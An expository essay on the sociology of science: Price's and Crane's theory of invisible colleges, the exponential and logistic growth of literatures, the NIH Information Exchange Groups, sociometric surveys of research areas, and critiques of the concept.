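# Invisible colleges and the growth curves of research areas

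## What Price and Crane set out to explain

An invisible college is an informal, geographically scattered group of productive researchers who work on the same problems and share their work with one another before and outside formal publication. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, gave the phrase this meaning in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), the sociologist Diana Crane combined it with another of Price's ideas, that scientific literatures grow along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as they near a limit. She used the two ideas to explain how a new line of research starts, who holds it together and why its growth eventually levels off.

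### Research areas and how their members communicate

The unit in this account is the research area, a set of related problems on which a limited number of scientists publish. It is smaller than a discipline and less permanent. The scientists may live in different countries, but they know or know of most of the others working on the same problems, and they tend to move on once the problems are solved. A discipline such as physics or sociology has departments, degrees and posts that survive the solution of any particular problem, whereas a research area has none of these and may not outlast the problems that brought its members together.

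Radioactivity in the early twentieth century was an area of this kind. Price gave his student Lawrence Badash a roll of microfilm of letters between two of its leading figures, the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the Yale radiochemist Bertram Boltwood. Price apparently saw in the letters a picture of a scientific community as well as a technical record, according to *Derek J. de S. Price (1922-83)*, a memoir by three of his first students (Yagi, Badash and Beaver, 1996). Badash edited the letters and, for his dissertation, counted the papers that Americans had published on radioactivity.

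The letters and the papers are examples of the two kinds of communication that the account depends on. Formal communication is the published record, made up of journal papers with their authors, dates and citations (references to earlier work). Informal communication is all unpublished communication between researchers, such as letters, drafts, visits and talk at a summer school.

Formal communication leaves much more evidence than informal communication. Papers and citations can be counted in a library, and from the early 1960s this became far easier with Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index, a printed register of which papers cite which. Yagi and colleagues recall that Price regarded the index as a scientific instrument. Most letters are thrown away and conversations leave no record, so anyone studying them has to rely on the participants' memories. A theory that gives informal groups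 the leading role is therefore about the part of science with the least evidence.

### Where the name comes from

The phrase "invisible college" is some three centuries older than the theory. *The Royal Society*, a page in MacTutor's online archive on the history of mathematics, dates the beginnings of the Royal Society of London to around 1645, when a group of men began meeting regularly to learn about nature by experiment. The group included Robert Boyle, John Wilkins, John Wallis, Christopher Wren and William Petty. Boyle wrote of "our invisible college" in letters of 1646 and 1647. The Society's charter passed the Great Seal on 15 July 1662.

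Historians disagree about whom Boyle meant by the "invisible college". On one reading, he meant the correspondents of Samuel Hartlib in London, of whom only Boyle and Petty later played a leading part in the Royal Society. The story that the invisible college became the Royal Society may be partly a later construction.

Price knowingly borrowed the term from Boyle. Robert Merton, the senior American sociologist of science, and Garfield, who made the citation index, say in their foreword to the 1986 edition of Price's book, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, that he extended it to informal groups of closely interacting scientists, small enough for all the members to deal with each other in person. Boyle's friends wrote letters before there were scientific journals, whereas the scientists Price described had far more journals than anyone could read. He thought they formed small groups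 to cope.

### Price and exponential growth

Price earned a doctorate in experimental physics at the University of London in 1946, found few jobs in physics, and went to Singapore to teach applied mathematics. There he took charge of the university's run of the *Philosophical Transactions*, the Royal Society's journal, and began to read it through. As he stacked the volumes by date, he noticed that the piles grew exponentially. Yagi and colleagues write that almost no one took an interest when he announced this. He earned a second doctorate, in history, at Cambridge in 1954, and from 1960 he built up a new department of the history of science and medicine at Yale, where he went on counting papers, journals, scientists and money.

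A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period, so each increase is larger than the last. The easiest way to describe such growth is by its doubling time, the number of years the quantity takes to double. Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, gives a doubling time of 10 to 15 years for the literature and manpower of science, and traces the pattern back nearly 300 years, to the time of Newton.

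Suppose the doubling time is 15 years. Three hundred years then contain twenty doublings, and

2 × 2 × 2 × … (twenty times) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Price estimated that science had grown by a factor of a little under a million in slightly less than 300 years.

Small changes in the doubling time make an enormous difference over three centuries. A doubling time of 10 years, the other end of Price's range, gives thirty doublings, or growth by a factor of about a billion. Merton and Garfield put the growth at a factor of a hundred thousand, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 18 years. These estimates differ by up to a factor of ten thousand, though all of them fit the description "exponential growth with a doubling time of a decade or two".

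Price called the exponential growth of science a "fundamental law", and as Pendlebury notes in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, he found it in the number of journals from the early eighteenth century to the early 1960s. Yagi and colleagues describe his students' own checks, which had mixed results. Eri Yagi, then in Tokyo, looked at Japanese series that included doctorates in science from 1898 to 1957 and the membership of the national society for physics and mathematics from 1877 to 1945. Nearly all her curves were exponential, doubling every 10 to 15 years. Donald Beaver found that the number of American scientific and technical journals had grown by an average of 7% a year over 180 years, doubling about every ten years. Badash spent the summer of 1961 counting the abstracts, journals, subscribers and staff of *Chemical Abstracts*, the American Chemical Society's digest of the chemical literature,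 but most of his plots showed no pattern.

Price's best-known line is that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. This follows from how quickly their number doubles. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, the number doubles three times within one career, and seven out of every eight scientists in history are still alive. With the same steady doubling, the proportion would have been the same in 1800 as in the 1960s.

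Growth of this kind cannot last. Price told his audiences that, if unchecked, it would soon consume the entire budget of the United States and turn every human being into a scientist. He therefore expected the curve to bend into an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. In a logistic curve, the yearly increases grow until a midpoint and then shrink, and the total approaches a ceiling without reaching it. The early part of the curve looks nearly the same as exponential growth, so it is hard to tell how far along a young field is.

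Price believed in 1965 that the growth of science as a whole had already begun to slow. Since about 1950, he wrote, the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen increasingly short of the old growth rate. He tended to look for large patterns. His former students remember lectures that were right in outline, though some of the supporting facts did not match the textbooks. Merton and Garfield remark that he liked to speak of "laws" where others would have said "hypotheses".

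### Crane and the meeting at Yale

Few American sociologists were interested in science in the late 1960s. In *How Scientists Communicate*, a short account of her book's origins, Crane (1989) says that much of the impetus for it came from outside sociology. She names Price and Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) described long periods in which scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until a crisis leads them to replace it. She also drew on research into how innovations spread through a population and on the sociologist Charles Kadushin's work on loosely bounded social groups.

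Price also held a small conference in his office at Yale for Susan Crawford, Nicholas Mullins, Gerald Zaltman and Crane, who were beginning to work along these lines. Crane does not give the date of the meeting or report what anyone said. According to her, the group's first studies were meant to find out whether a sociology of research areas had any subject matter. The researchers wanted to know whether scientists communicated with one another about their research and formed groups in some meaningful sense, or simply read one another's work without any personal contact.

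That last possibility was serious, because a mathematician can use a theorem without having met or written to the person who proved it. If everyone in an area worked like that, the area would still have papers, citations and a growth curve, but no group for a sociologist to study.

Crane looked for an answer in one area of mathematics and one of rural sociology, and concluded that the groups were real. She used this finding to build a model of how research areas change over time, but each study behind it examined its area at only one point in time. She calls the model "in a sense, highly speculative" and says that the data were very limited.

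By 1989, Crane thought that later studies had mostly supported her claims. Merton and Garfield had written in 1986 that the early studies by Crane and Mullins largely confirmed Price's conception of the invisible college. Crane and Mullins had both sat in Price's office, so these first confirmations came from his own circle. Their findings may still be right, but people with less of a stake in Price's conception need to test it too.

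### Two claims

Price and Crane made two separate claims. The first is that a small informal group organizes a research area. Its members hear of results early, bring in newcomers and influence what others choose to work on. The claim would be false for an area whose authors knew one another only through their publications. It would also be false for an area with many friendly groups if none of them had much effect on the direction of the work.

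The other claim is that the literature of a research area follows a logistic curve because ideas spread through the informal group. Harvey (2012), in the entry *Invisible college* in his glossary of social research, quotes Crane as attributing logistic growth to the "exploitation of intellectual innovations by a particular type of social community". Someone has a fruitful idea, those in personal contact with that person take it up, and each of them publishes and draws in others. Later the problem at the centre of the area loses its interest, and the group declines. Harvey also reports a corollary that is easier to check than the claim itself. Crane held that where researchers have little or no personal contact, a literature grows in a straight line, by roughly the same number of papers every year.

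Most of the difficulty lies in showing that invisible colleges cause the growth curve. Price had an explanation of exponential growth that did not involve groups. He calculated that the average paper receives about one citation a year and that it takes about twelve citations to make a new paper, so every twelve existing papers give rise to one more each year. That is growth of about 8% a year, which implies a doubling time of just under nine years, a little shorter than the range he gives in the same article. The ceilings he had in mind for whole countries were limits of literature, manpower and money, which do not depend on who talks to whom. A literature could follow a perfect S-curve for reasons like these, so the curve alone would not show that an invisible college had produced it.

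AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as intended, is a recent case for testing both claims, because its community formed largely around public online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The kinds of exchanges that Price's scientists conducted through letters and drafts are public and dated on these forums. However, the area is so young that it is hard to tell where it falls on any growth curve.

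## Price's invisible college and its first test

Price's argument for invisible colleges starts from the premise that a scientist can read about the same number of papers each year while the literature keeps doubling. If it doubles every 15 years, someone who can just manage to read every new paper in a research area at the start of a 45-year career will be able to read only an eighth of the new ones by the end.

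In *Little Science, Big Science*, Price argued that the leading researchers in an area deal with this by exchanging a large group for a small one and following people instead of journals. Each keeps in direct touch with about a hundred colleagues, hears from them what is going on, and can safely leave most published papers unread.

The hundred members live in different cities and countries. Price described how they travel a circuit of laboratories, conferences and summer schools, meeting a few at a time. Over several years nearly all of them work with one another, though they may never all be in one room. Between visits they send each other drafts.

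Membership also brings prestige, because an invitation to a small meeting shows that the leading people in the area regard the researcher as one of them. Prestige helps members win grants and visiting posts, which pay for more travel, and gives others in the group more reason to send them drafts. The group therefore grows stronger over time. Researchers outside it depend on the journals and get the same news months later.

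### Why about a hundred

Price's main reason for a limit of about a hundred was the effort that personal contact takes. In a group of 100, each member has 99 colleagues to keep up with. One letter, visit or exchange of drafts a year with each comes to about two a week. In a group of 200, it comes to nearly four a week, on top of research and teaching. Such a limit is approximate, so "about a hundred" is best read as an order of magnitude.

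Price's work on productivity also gives a figure of 100, but only for large fields. According to his square-root law, about half the papers in a field come from a group whose size is the square root of the total number of authors. In a field of 10,000 authors, that is 100 people, and anyone in touch with all of them would know about half of what the field produces. In an area of 400 authors, it is only 20 people, a fifth of the number that the limit on personal contact would allow.

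In his 1965 article, Price drew a third estimate from citations. New papers tend to cite other recent papers, and he found that these citations join papers into dense clumps with few links between them. A typical clump was the work of about 100 authors, "give or take a factor of two". He wrote that such a clump "may often be identified with" the invisible college in its field.

The agreement with his earlier figure is encouraging but weak evidence. Price presented the results without their "mathematical and statistical detail", and the number of authors in a cluster depends on how many links an analyst requires before counting two papers as connected. He had also published his estimate of a hundred before he reported the clusters. Above all, citations show that authors used one another's papers, which they could have done without exchanging letters.

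### The Information Exchange Groups

To study an invisible college directly, researchers need to know who belongs to it, but informal groups do not keep membership lists. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) created an exception in 1961. *The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) describes how Errett Albritton, an NIH administrator, worked out a scheme with two biochemists, David Green and Philip Handler. Unpublished work would circulate by post within networks they called Information Exchange Groups.

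A member could send the NIH any communication, such as a draft paper, a comment or a technical note. The NIH paid to copy it and post it to every other member as a numbered "memo". Members were not supposed to cite a memo without permission, but they agreed to accept it as evidence of who had reached a result first. Every cover carried the slogan "continuing international congress by mail".

Green chaired Information Exchange Group No. 1, which covered oxidative phosphorylation, in which cells use the energy in food to make their main chemical fuel, and the electron transport that drives it. The group began with 32 members and, by Cobb's account, had 386 within four years. The first proposal used the phrase "leading investigators", but the organizers soon opened the groups to anyone above the level of graduate student and let each group's chairman decide who could join.

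Some of the best-connected biologists did not want the service. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had spent much of the previous six years circulating informal papers in a private network called the RNA Tie Club. He told Albritton that there was already too much careless and rapid communication in his field. Sydney Brenner, another leading molecular biologist, replied in 1963 that existing informal contacts were enough. These are only two letters, but they are what one would expect from Price's account. People inside an invisible college already get the news, so a public service offers them less. According to Green, the groups brought researchers outside the United States, including some in communist countries, as up to date as their American colleagues.

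Crick's opposition later softened. He sent the seventh group a memo on his "wobble hypothesis", which explains how the cell's machinery reads the genetic code. But he also complained to Albritton about multiple copies of memos "pouring into our laboratory".

By the end of 1965, the programme had 3,663 participants in 46 countries and had sent out 2,561 different memos. About 80% of the memos were articles, and journals had already accepted around a third of those. The groups circulated the kind of drafts that Price had described, but debate was rare, so they reproduced little of the conversation that went with such drafts.

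### What Price and Beaver found

Price saw that the first group offered a way to look inside an invisible college. He and Donald Beaver, the student who had counted American scientific journals, published the results as "Collaboration in an Invisible College" in *American Psychologist* in 1966. Garfield (2005) reported in a mailing-list note that other authors had cited the article 179 times by then, and that the 1986 edition of Price's book did not credit Beaver as the article's co-author.

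Because the memos carried their authors' names and the group had a list of members, Price and Beaver could see who wrote, how often and with whom, and who received memos without writing any. They counted 286 non-authors. Cobb's figure of 386 members comes from a separate count, so the two numbers cannot be used to calculate the proportion of members who wrote nothing. Still, 286 is a large number for a group whose purpose was exchange. For these members, the group worked much like a journal, except that the memos were free and arrived earlier.

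Price and Beaver then looked at co-authorship. They treated two people who wrote a memo together as connected, and anyone who wrote another memo with either of them joined the same cluster. The memo writers split into separate clusters. The most productive authors generally collaborated the most, and the single most productive author collaborated far more than anyone else.

They concluded that the group had a small core of very active researchers and a large floating population. People in the floating population typically wrote one or two papers with members of the core and then left the research area, which makes them transient authors. Price had noticed the same pattern in science as a whole a year earlier, writing that most authors who have published only one or two papers do not continue.

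*Little Science, Big Science* describes a different kind of group, in which a hundred colleagues all dealt with one another more or less as equals. In the exchange group, a few people wrote a great deal, many wrote a little with their help, and others only read. By Cobb's figure, the group was also about four times the size Price had proposed. This doesn't necessarily contradict Price, because the NIH copied and posted the memos, so a member could receive everyone's memos without knowing any of the people who wrote them. If the group contained an invisible college, it was probably the core.

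The study does not show that the members of the core were in close touch with one another. Co-authorship requires closer contact than most professional relationships, and people who write together often work in the same laboratory. The clusters could have mostly corresponded to separate laboratories, each under a productive head, and lists of authors don't show how much those heads talked to one another. Crane later tried to settle the matter in other research areas by asking researchers whom they were in contact with.

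Unlike the author lists, surveys of the exchange groups' members offer some evidence that informal exchange shapes research. Cobb reports that 94% of those who replied said that reading a memo had positively influenced a research decision, and 68% thought that the memos had saved time and money. However, the members had chosen to join, and those who liked the service were probably more likely to reply.

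### How the exchange groups ended

The groups grew quickly, and their costs grew faster. Every memo went to every member, so the number of copies was the number of memos times the number of members. If each member kept writing at the same rate, doubling the membership would quadruple the number of copies. The first group's growth from 32 to 386 members would have increased the number of copies about 145-fold. More than 1,100 scientists signed up for the seventh group as soon as it opened in 1966. Each copy cost between 10 and 50 cents, and the NIH expected to be spending $400,000 a year by 1967.

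Journal publishers and editors acted against the memos before the money ran out. In April 1966, the American Association of Immunologists, which published *The Journal of Immunology*, voted 56 to 39 against publishing articles that the immunopathology group had already circulated. That September, editors representing 13 journals, including leading biochemical ones, met in Vienna and decided to refuse any article that had gone out as a memo. Most had not consulted their societies or editorial boards.

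A biochemist now had to choose between sending a draft to the group and publishing it in a leading journal, and few could do without publication. In November the NIH announced that it would close the groups the following March. Heenan and Weeks's study of the programme, *Informal Communication Among Scientists* (1971), gives 1 February 1967 as the end of NIH sponsorship.

The editors' stated objections were duplicate publication, copyright and the danger of unreviewed work. *Nature* complained of uneven quality, and the editor of *Science* complained of "government-subsidised shoddy merchandise". Green thought the real reason was that the editors feared for the standing of their journals, because the groups were distributing papers six months to a year before the journals did. Green had helped to found the scheme and was bitter about its end, but the immunologists' own meeting had also warned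 that the memos might "ultimately supersede" the journals.

Only the sixth group, on interferon (a protein that cells make in response to viruses), continued. Its 250 members voted 93% in favour of continuing, limited memos to eight pages, and circulated them until at least the late 1970s. The group's size was not far above the top of Price's range.

### Network, elite and power group

Price and Beaver describe the invisible college as an "in group" whose members know what everyone else of importance in the area is doing. They also call the members a "power group" made up of "everybody who is really somebody in a field". These members may control research money and laboratory space, decide who gains prestige, and determine which new ideas succeed. Price again linked elitism and invisible colleges in the title of a 1971 note, *Some remarks on elitism in information and the invisible college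 phenomenon*.

This treats a communication network, an elite and a power group as the same thing. A communication network consists of people who regularly exchange work, and letters, memos or survey answers can show that it exists. An elite consists of the people who produce the most or whose work others rate most highly, whether or not they speak to one another. A power group decides what other people can do, for instance by awarding grants or accepting papers. An investigator has to look at decisions to find one.

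Price had a reason to expect the same people in all three. Good work brings prestige, which brings invitations, and people with both are likely to end up on the committees that distribute money. But each step can fail, since a brilliant researcher may work alone and a well-connected one may have no say over grants.

The exchange groups show how different a communication network, an elite and a group with power can be. The first group was a communication network, but it was open to almost any qualified researcher and included many people who never wrote a memo, so membership did not mark someone as part of an elite. The group also had little power. Some members and even some chairmen were editors or associate editors of journals, and Albritton had hoped that this would let the groups and the journals coexist peacefully. The editors who met in Vienna could close a programme with thousands of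 participants because they controlled publication, and they did not need a network of shared research to do it.

Crane defined an invisible college as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research ...", in a passage quoted in Harvey's entry in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*. This definition is easier to test than Price's because it only requires showing that the researchers communicate. But it leaves out power, the part of Price's account that would matter most to a researcher who cannot get a grant.

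Nicholas Mullins, who had been at Price's meeting at Yale, looked for the power group among scientists who advise the US government. These advisers can influence which research the government supports, so if invisible colleges had power over policy, the same well-connected people should have served on advisory committees repeatedly. Mullins (1985), in *Invisible colleges as science elites*, found no sign of an elite structure in who became an adviser, how long they served or where. The only long-term advisers were people who sat on a committee because of another office they held. He concluded that advisory groups could not be part of the circuits Price had described.

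Mullins also suggested why people might have believed in elite control. The advisory committees grew slowly from 1951 to 1957, rapidly from 1957 to 1966, and not at all from 1967 to 1972, while the number of scientists eligible to serve followed its own pattern of growth. He thought the combination might have created the impression of a closed circle. Simple arithmetic shows one way this could happen. If the number of eligible scientists had kept doubling every 15 years, it would have risen by about a quarter between 1967 and 1972. With no new seats, each scientist's chance of getting one would have fallen by about a fifth, even if the government had chosen members at random.

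The result is evidence against the existence of a national circle of advisers drawn from the invisible colleges. It is much weaker evidence about power inside a single research area, where a few people who never advise the government may decide who gets a post or which papers appear. The Vienna editors had that kind of power over biochemistry through their journals.

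## Crane's two research areas and the social circle

Price and Beaver could work out from the exchange group's memos who had written together, but not who talked to each other. Diana Crane asked researchers this directly in a mailed questionnaire. She published the results for one research area in 1969, in the *American Sociological Review* article *Social Structure in a Group of Scientists*, and added a second area in *Invisible Colleges*.

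The first area was the diffusion of agricultural innovations, the study in rural sociology of how new seeds, machines and methods spread among farmers. It grew out of the work of Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross at Iowa State University. In a later history of the field, Valente and Everett Rogers describe how this approach spread in the 1950s and 1960s to an invisible college of rural sociologists in the Midwest, and from there to other disciplines. Rogers was a diffusion researcher himself, and Crane drew on his *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) when she wrote about the spread of ideas among scientists, so to some extent she was applying the rural sociologists' own theory to them.

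The second area was finite-group theory. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations in which combining any two, or reversing one, gives an operation that is also in the collection. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a finite group. According to Quality Research International's glossary entry, Crane's study included 221 authors in rural sociology and 102 in mathematics.

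### Who belonged to an area

Crane identified the members of each research area from the published literature. She counted anyone who had published on the topic as a member, however briefly they had worked on it, and anyone else as an outsider, even if they talked to members every week.

This is a sensible rule for a group without a membership list, but the results depend on how the analyst defines the topic. Suppose a sociologist has written a dozen papers on how new ideas spread, and only two of them deal with farmers. She would be a minor, transient author on a list of papers about farm innovations, but a core author on a list of papers about diffusion in general. *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (Chubin, 1985), a review of the research that followed Crane's book, makes this point about core and transient authors in general. The sociologists Gilbert and Woolgar had already made a similar complaint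 about Crane's growth curves.

Crane set two conditions for concluding that a research area had a social organization. Scientists who had published in the area should have more social ties with one another than with scientists who had not. They should also differ in how much they took part in the area's social life, so that an investigator could tell central members from marginal ones.

The questionnaire covered several kinds of tie: informal discussion of research, collaboration, teacher-student relationships, and influence on the choice of a problem. Each name a respondent gave is a sociometric choice, which one can picture as an arrow from the respondent to the person named. The Research Center for Group Dynamics at the University of Michigan traces the method to the 1930s, when the psychiatrist Jacob Moreno and Helen Hall Jennings developed sociometry to measure social relationships.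 Moreno drew people as points and their relationships as lines, for example to show which children in a classroom were friends.

Some of these ties are better evidence of contact than others. A student and a thesis director usually deal with each other for years. But a stranger's paper can influence someone's choice of problem, so an answer about influence does not show that the two people were ever in touch.

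### Direct and indirect ties

Two researchers who have never met can be connected through other people. If a student talks to her supervisor and the supervisor talks to a colleague in another state, the colleague's news can reach the student. Crane used a method that the sociologist James Coleman had developed to find such chains. *Diana Crane* (2011), a blog post that summarizes her article, describes the method as repeatedly multiplying a table of choices.

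In an invented example, four authors, H, X, Y and Z, each name one other person. H is highly productive. The other three name H, and H names X. In the table, a 1 means the author in that row named the author in that column.

| | H | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **X** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Y** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Z** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y did not name X. To count the two-step chains from Y to X, take each of the four authors in turn as the go-between, multiply Y's choice of that person by that person's choice of X, and add the results:

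(1 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (0 × 0) = 1.

The single chain runs through H, because Y named H and H named X. Multiplying the table by itself counts the two-step chains for every pair, and multiplying the result by the original table counts the three-step chains. In *Connectivity and Generalized Cliques in Sociometric Group Structure*, Luce had earlier used such chains to define a looser kind of clique, in which members need not all have direct ties as long as short chains connect them.

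The result depends on whether ties have a direction. If they do, Y can reach X, but X cannot reach Y, because nobody named Y. For a conversation or a joint paper, it makes more sense to count the tie both ways. All four authors can then reach one another in at most two steps, but every chain runs through H, so the other three would have no ties if H left.

### What the rural sociologists answered

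Crane sorted the rural sociologists by how many papers they had published in the area and whether they were still working in it. The blog post gives these numbers, from which the percentages follow:

| Group | Papers in the area | Still working in it | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High producers | more than 10 | yes | 8 | 5% |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | yes | 11 | 7% |
| Aspirants | fewer than 4 | yes | 33 | 22% |
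| Defectors | 4 to 10 | no | 9 | 6% |
| Transients | fewer than 4 | no | 86 | 59% |

The groups add up to 147 people, about 67% of the 221 authors. If the others did not reply or Crane could not trace them, that was her response rate. People who had left the area had the least reason to fill in a form about it, so transient authors may have made up more than 59% of all 221.

None of the eight authors who had published at least eleven papers had left the area, compared with nine of the 20 who had published four to ten and 86 of the 119 who had published fewer. Someone who leaves early has little time to write eleven papers, so the difference does not necessarily mean that productive authors are more loyal to an area. Some of the aspirants were probably transient authors who had not left yet.

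Social ties were just as uneven. The high producers had close ties with one another and with outsiders, while members of one of the less productive groups had weaker ties with both. A large proportion of the choices made by members of the other groups went to the high producers, who had also written papers with many people in the area and supervised theses in it. Crane traced the indirect ties with Coleman's method and found that a less productive author with a tie to at least one highly productive author belonged to a large network of influence and communication, so her second condition held.

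The high producers would have had many ties even if nobody had sought them out for advice. Someone who has written more than ten papers has had more chances to acquire co-authors than someone who has written one, and has probably worked long enough to have had students. The ties still matter, because a supervisor can pass news to a former student. But they don't show whether being well connected made people productive or the other way around.

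### Names from outside the area

The first condition did not hold as Crane had stated it. Respondents named people who had never published in the area about as often as people who had (51% and 49%, according to the blog post).

This weakens the idea of a research community less than it seems to, because respondents had far more outsiders to name. Suppose each respondent could have named any of 220 other authors in the area or 2,000 sociologists outside it. If the topic made no difference, about 10% of the choices would have gone to authors in the area. The actual share was 49%, about five times as high, so respondents favoured their own area. The 2,000 is only an illustration, but any realistic number would lead to the same conclusion.

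Respondents also named many different outsiders, so the rural sociologists' area had no clear boundary. An outsider was less likely than a member to receive more than two choices, and only one outsider received more than ten. No outside group therefore matched the influence of the high producers, who formed the area's recognizable centre.

Sociology as a whole seems to be open in the same way. Moody later studied co-authorship across the discipline and found a large cohesive core that had been growing since the late 1960s. Whether sociologists had ever co-authored depended partly on their specialty, but specialty was only weakly related to their position in the network.

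Crane regarded openness as a strength. According to Quality Research International, she contrasted invisible colleges with "schools", in which disciples accept a leader's ideas uncritically and reject outside influence. A school may found its own journal to get around critical referees. Her example was the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, a group Krantz had studied. She thought a research area needed some closure for knowledge to accumulate, but also enough contact with other areas to keep it from becoming dogmatic.

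The survey fits this argument but does little to test it. Crane relied on Krantz's separate research for evidence on schools, so there are no results from the same questionnaire in a school to show whether 51% is a high proportion of outside choices.

### How the mathematicians compare

The breakdown into five groups and the 49 to 51 split come from the rural sociologists alone, so neither can be assumed to hold for mathematics. Crane claimed that both areas had a common structure. According to her book, a small number of people in each area brought in many of the others and influenced their work.

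A small influential group is more surprising in finite-group theory than in rural sociology, because mathematicians need no shared equipment or fieldwork and can build on a published theorem without speaking to its author. Crane also thought that shared paradigms were less evident in the social sciences, where theoretical conflicts tend to be long. If such a group appears in both fields, the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to either.

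The 102 mathematicians were close to Price's limit of about a hundred colleagues, so in principle each of them could have dealt with all the others. The 221 rural sociologists were well over it. Crane found a few people with outsized influence in both areas, so the effort of keeping in touch cannot be the whole reason that such people emerge. Uneven productivity could produce them in an area of any size.

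Where the researchers lived may also have mattered. Valente and Rogers place the rural sociologists' invisible college in the Midwest. Colleagues in neighbouring states can meet more easily than Price's scientists, who were spread over several countries. The rural sociologists' case is therefore good evidence that informal groups exist, but weaker evidence that they hold together across long distances.

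### The social circle

The structure Crane found was too loose for most of the terms sociologists used for groups. It had no officers or rules, and most of its members did not know one another. She compared it to a social circle, Charles Kadushin's term for a group whose members share interests and are mostly linked through other people.

Chubin lists five features of a social circle, which he takes from Bystryn, a later author. A circle has no clear boundary, its members interact largely through intermediaries, and it has no formal leader. It also has no established structures or norms, because people join it to deal with shared needs and interests. It tends to form around existing structures.

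Most of this fits the rural sociologists well. Their choices of people outside the area show that the circle had no boundary, and Coleman's method reveals the indirect ties. The high producers had influence without holding any office in the area. The ties between students and thesis directors show how the circle formed around an existing structure, the universities.

The absence of norms is harder to reconcile with Crane's account. Quality Research International reports that in her view invisible colleges set norms for what members work on, how they deal with one another and whom they cite. The two could be reconciled if the small group at the circle's centre sets norms but the circle as a whole has none. The survey does not settle the matter, because a list of who named whom cannot show that anyone followed a norm.

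Crane used the term "invisible college" only for that central group, which she described in her book as a "network of productive scientists linking separate groups of collaborators within a research area". A group of collaborators might be a professor with several current and former students. The members of each group know one another well, and the professors connect the groups by keeping in touch with each other.

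This differs from the group that Price described in 1963, in which a hundred colleagues all dealt with one another directly, which takes 4,950 relationships. In Crane's version, most members of a research area have no direct tie to each other, and only the few at the centre need to know one another.

A rough calculation with the 147 rural sociologists shows how much effort this saves. Suppose the eight high producers all knew one another, which makes 28 ties, and each of the other 139 authors had a single tie, to one of the eight. Then 167 ties would connect the whole area, and news could pass between any two authors in at most three steps. Each high producer would have about 24 contacts on average, including the other seven, far fewer than the 99 in Price's group. The real network was messier, but the calculation shows that a research area can grow well beyond a hundred people without any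 member needing that many contacts.

The exchange group that Price and Beaver studied also fits Crane's version better than Price's original description. In her terms, the group was a social circle with a possible invisible college at its centre.

But a circle of this kind is more vulnerable than Price's group to the loss of a single member. If one of the eight high producers in the example retires, 17 people lose their only tie to the area, whereas the other 99 members of Price's group would still be in touch after a retirement because they all know each other.

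### A test among sleep researchers

Susan Crawford, who had also been at Price's meeting at Yale, asked similar questions about research on sleep. *Informal communication among scientists in sleep research* (Crawford, 1971) used sociometric techniques to map who was in contact with whom. She found a single informal network that included 73% of the scientists. A core group within it attracted a disproportionately large number of the contacts. Its members were more productive, more cited and more widely read than the others.

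According to Crawford, information that reached the core could pass from there to 95% of the scientists in the network through at most one intermediary, which means two steps or fewer. Two scientists outside the core could be further apart. If each was two steps from the same core scientist, a message between them might need four steps.

The 95% applies only to the scientists inside the network, who made up 73% of the sleep researchers in the study. About 69% of all the sleep researchers were therefore within two steps of the network's core.

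The 73% figure is weaker evidence of social organization than it sounds. In a large network whose ties form at random, an average of about 1.8 ties per person is enough to connect 73% of the people, directly or indirectly. Most researchers have at least a couple of professional contacts, so we would expect a single large network with or without an invisible college. The core is stronger evidence, because random ties would not concentrate so heavily on a few scientists, and those few would not tend to be the most cited.

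Crawford's study also supports Crane's because it reached a similar result from the opposite direction. Crane first sorted people by productivity and then found that the productive ones had the most ties. Crawford started with the people who had the most contacts and found that they were the productive ones. The two studies found the same kind of core in unrelated subjects. They were not fully independent, however, since both investigators had begun with Price's encouragement.

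### What a single survey leaves out

Neither study followed the same researchers over time, which is one of the limits Crane admitted in 1989. A survey from one year can show that students had ties with high producers, but not that those ties drew them into the area. The students may have chosen the topic first and looked for a supervisor afterwards. The stages of growth in her book depend on the ties coming before the choice of topic.

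Published papers have dates, so she could partly get around the problem. Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969), in *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, report a study of all the publications in one problem area in sociology over 25 years. About a third of the area's innovations came from its early stages, when only 5% of its eventual authors had published in it. In an area of 221 authors, that would be 11 people. A small group of early authors supplied a large share of the ideas, as Crane's account requires, but publication dates cannot show whether later authors got those ideas from conversation or from reading.

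The surveys also recorded very little about what the researchers discussed. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom complained in his review of *Invisible Colleges* that Crane had written "almost nothing about the intellectual content" of her two areas or the personalities in them. Crane agreed in 1989 that the early studies had concentrated on how scientists communicate and much less on what they communicate. This hardly affects the finding that scientists were in touch, but it matters a good deal for the larger claim that informal contact shapes research. A respondent's tie with a high producer might have been a conversation that changed the direction of a project or a polite exchange of reprints. Harry Collins later went further and questioned whether a questionnaire could capture such exchanges at all.

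## Objections to the invisible college as a category

Crane and Crawford found that researchers in an area talk to one another and that a few of them have far more contacts than the rest. Most critics did not dispute this, but they doubted that these contacts make the researchers a distinct kind of group, one that exists whether or not a sociologist looks for it and that changes what scientists do.

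### Who draws the boundary

The sociologist Steve Woolgar distinguished between identifying a group that already exists and defining one by deciding who counts as a member. A defined group exists only because of that decision. As Chubin explains Woolgar's point, what one researcher considers a discovery, another may consider an arbitrary choice of whom to include.

Crane's membership lists depended on how she defined each topic. If several reasonable definitions pick out different people, and nothing in the research area shows which is right, then the investigator has at least partly created the group.

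Surveys of contacts have the same weakness as lists of papers. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) described how Crawford asked sleep researchers whom they had contacted at least three times in the past year. She placed scientists in the core if they had that much contact with at least six others. Collins saw no reason to choose three contacts over two or four, and noted that adding or removing a single link can join two cliques or split one.

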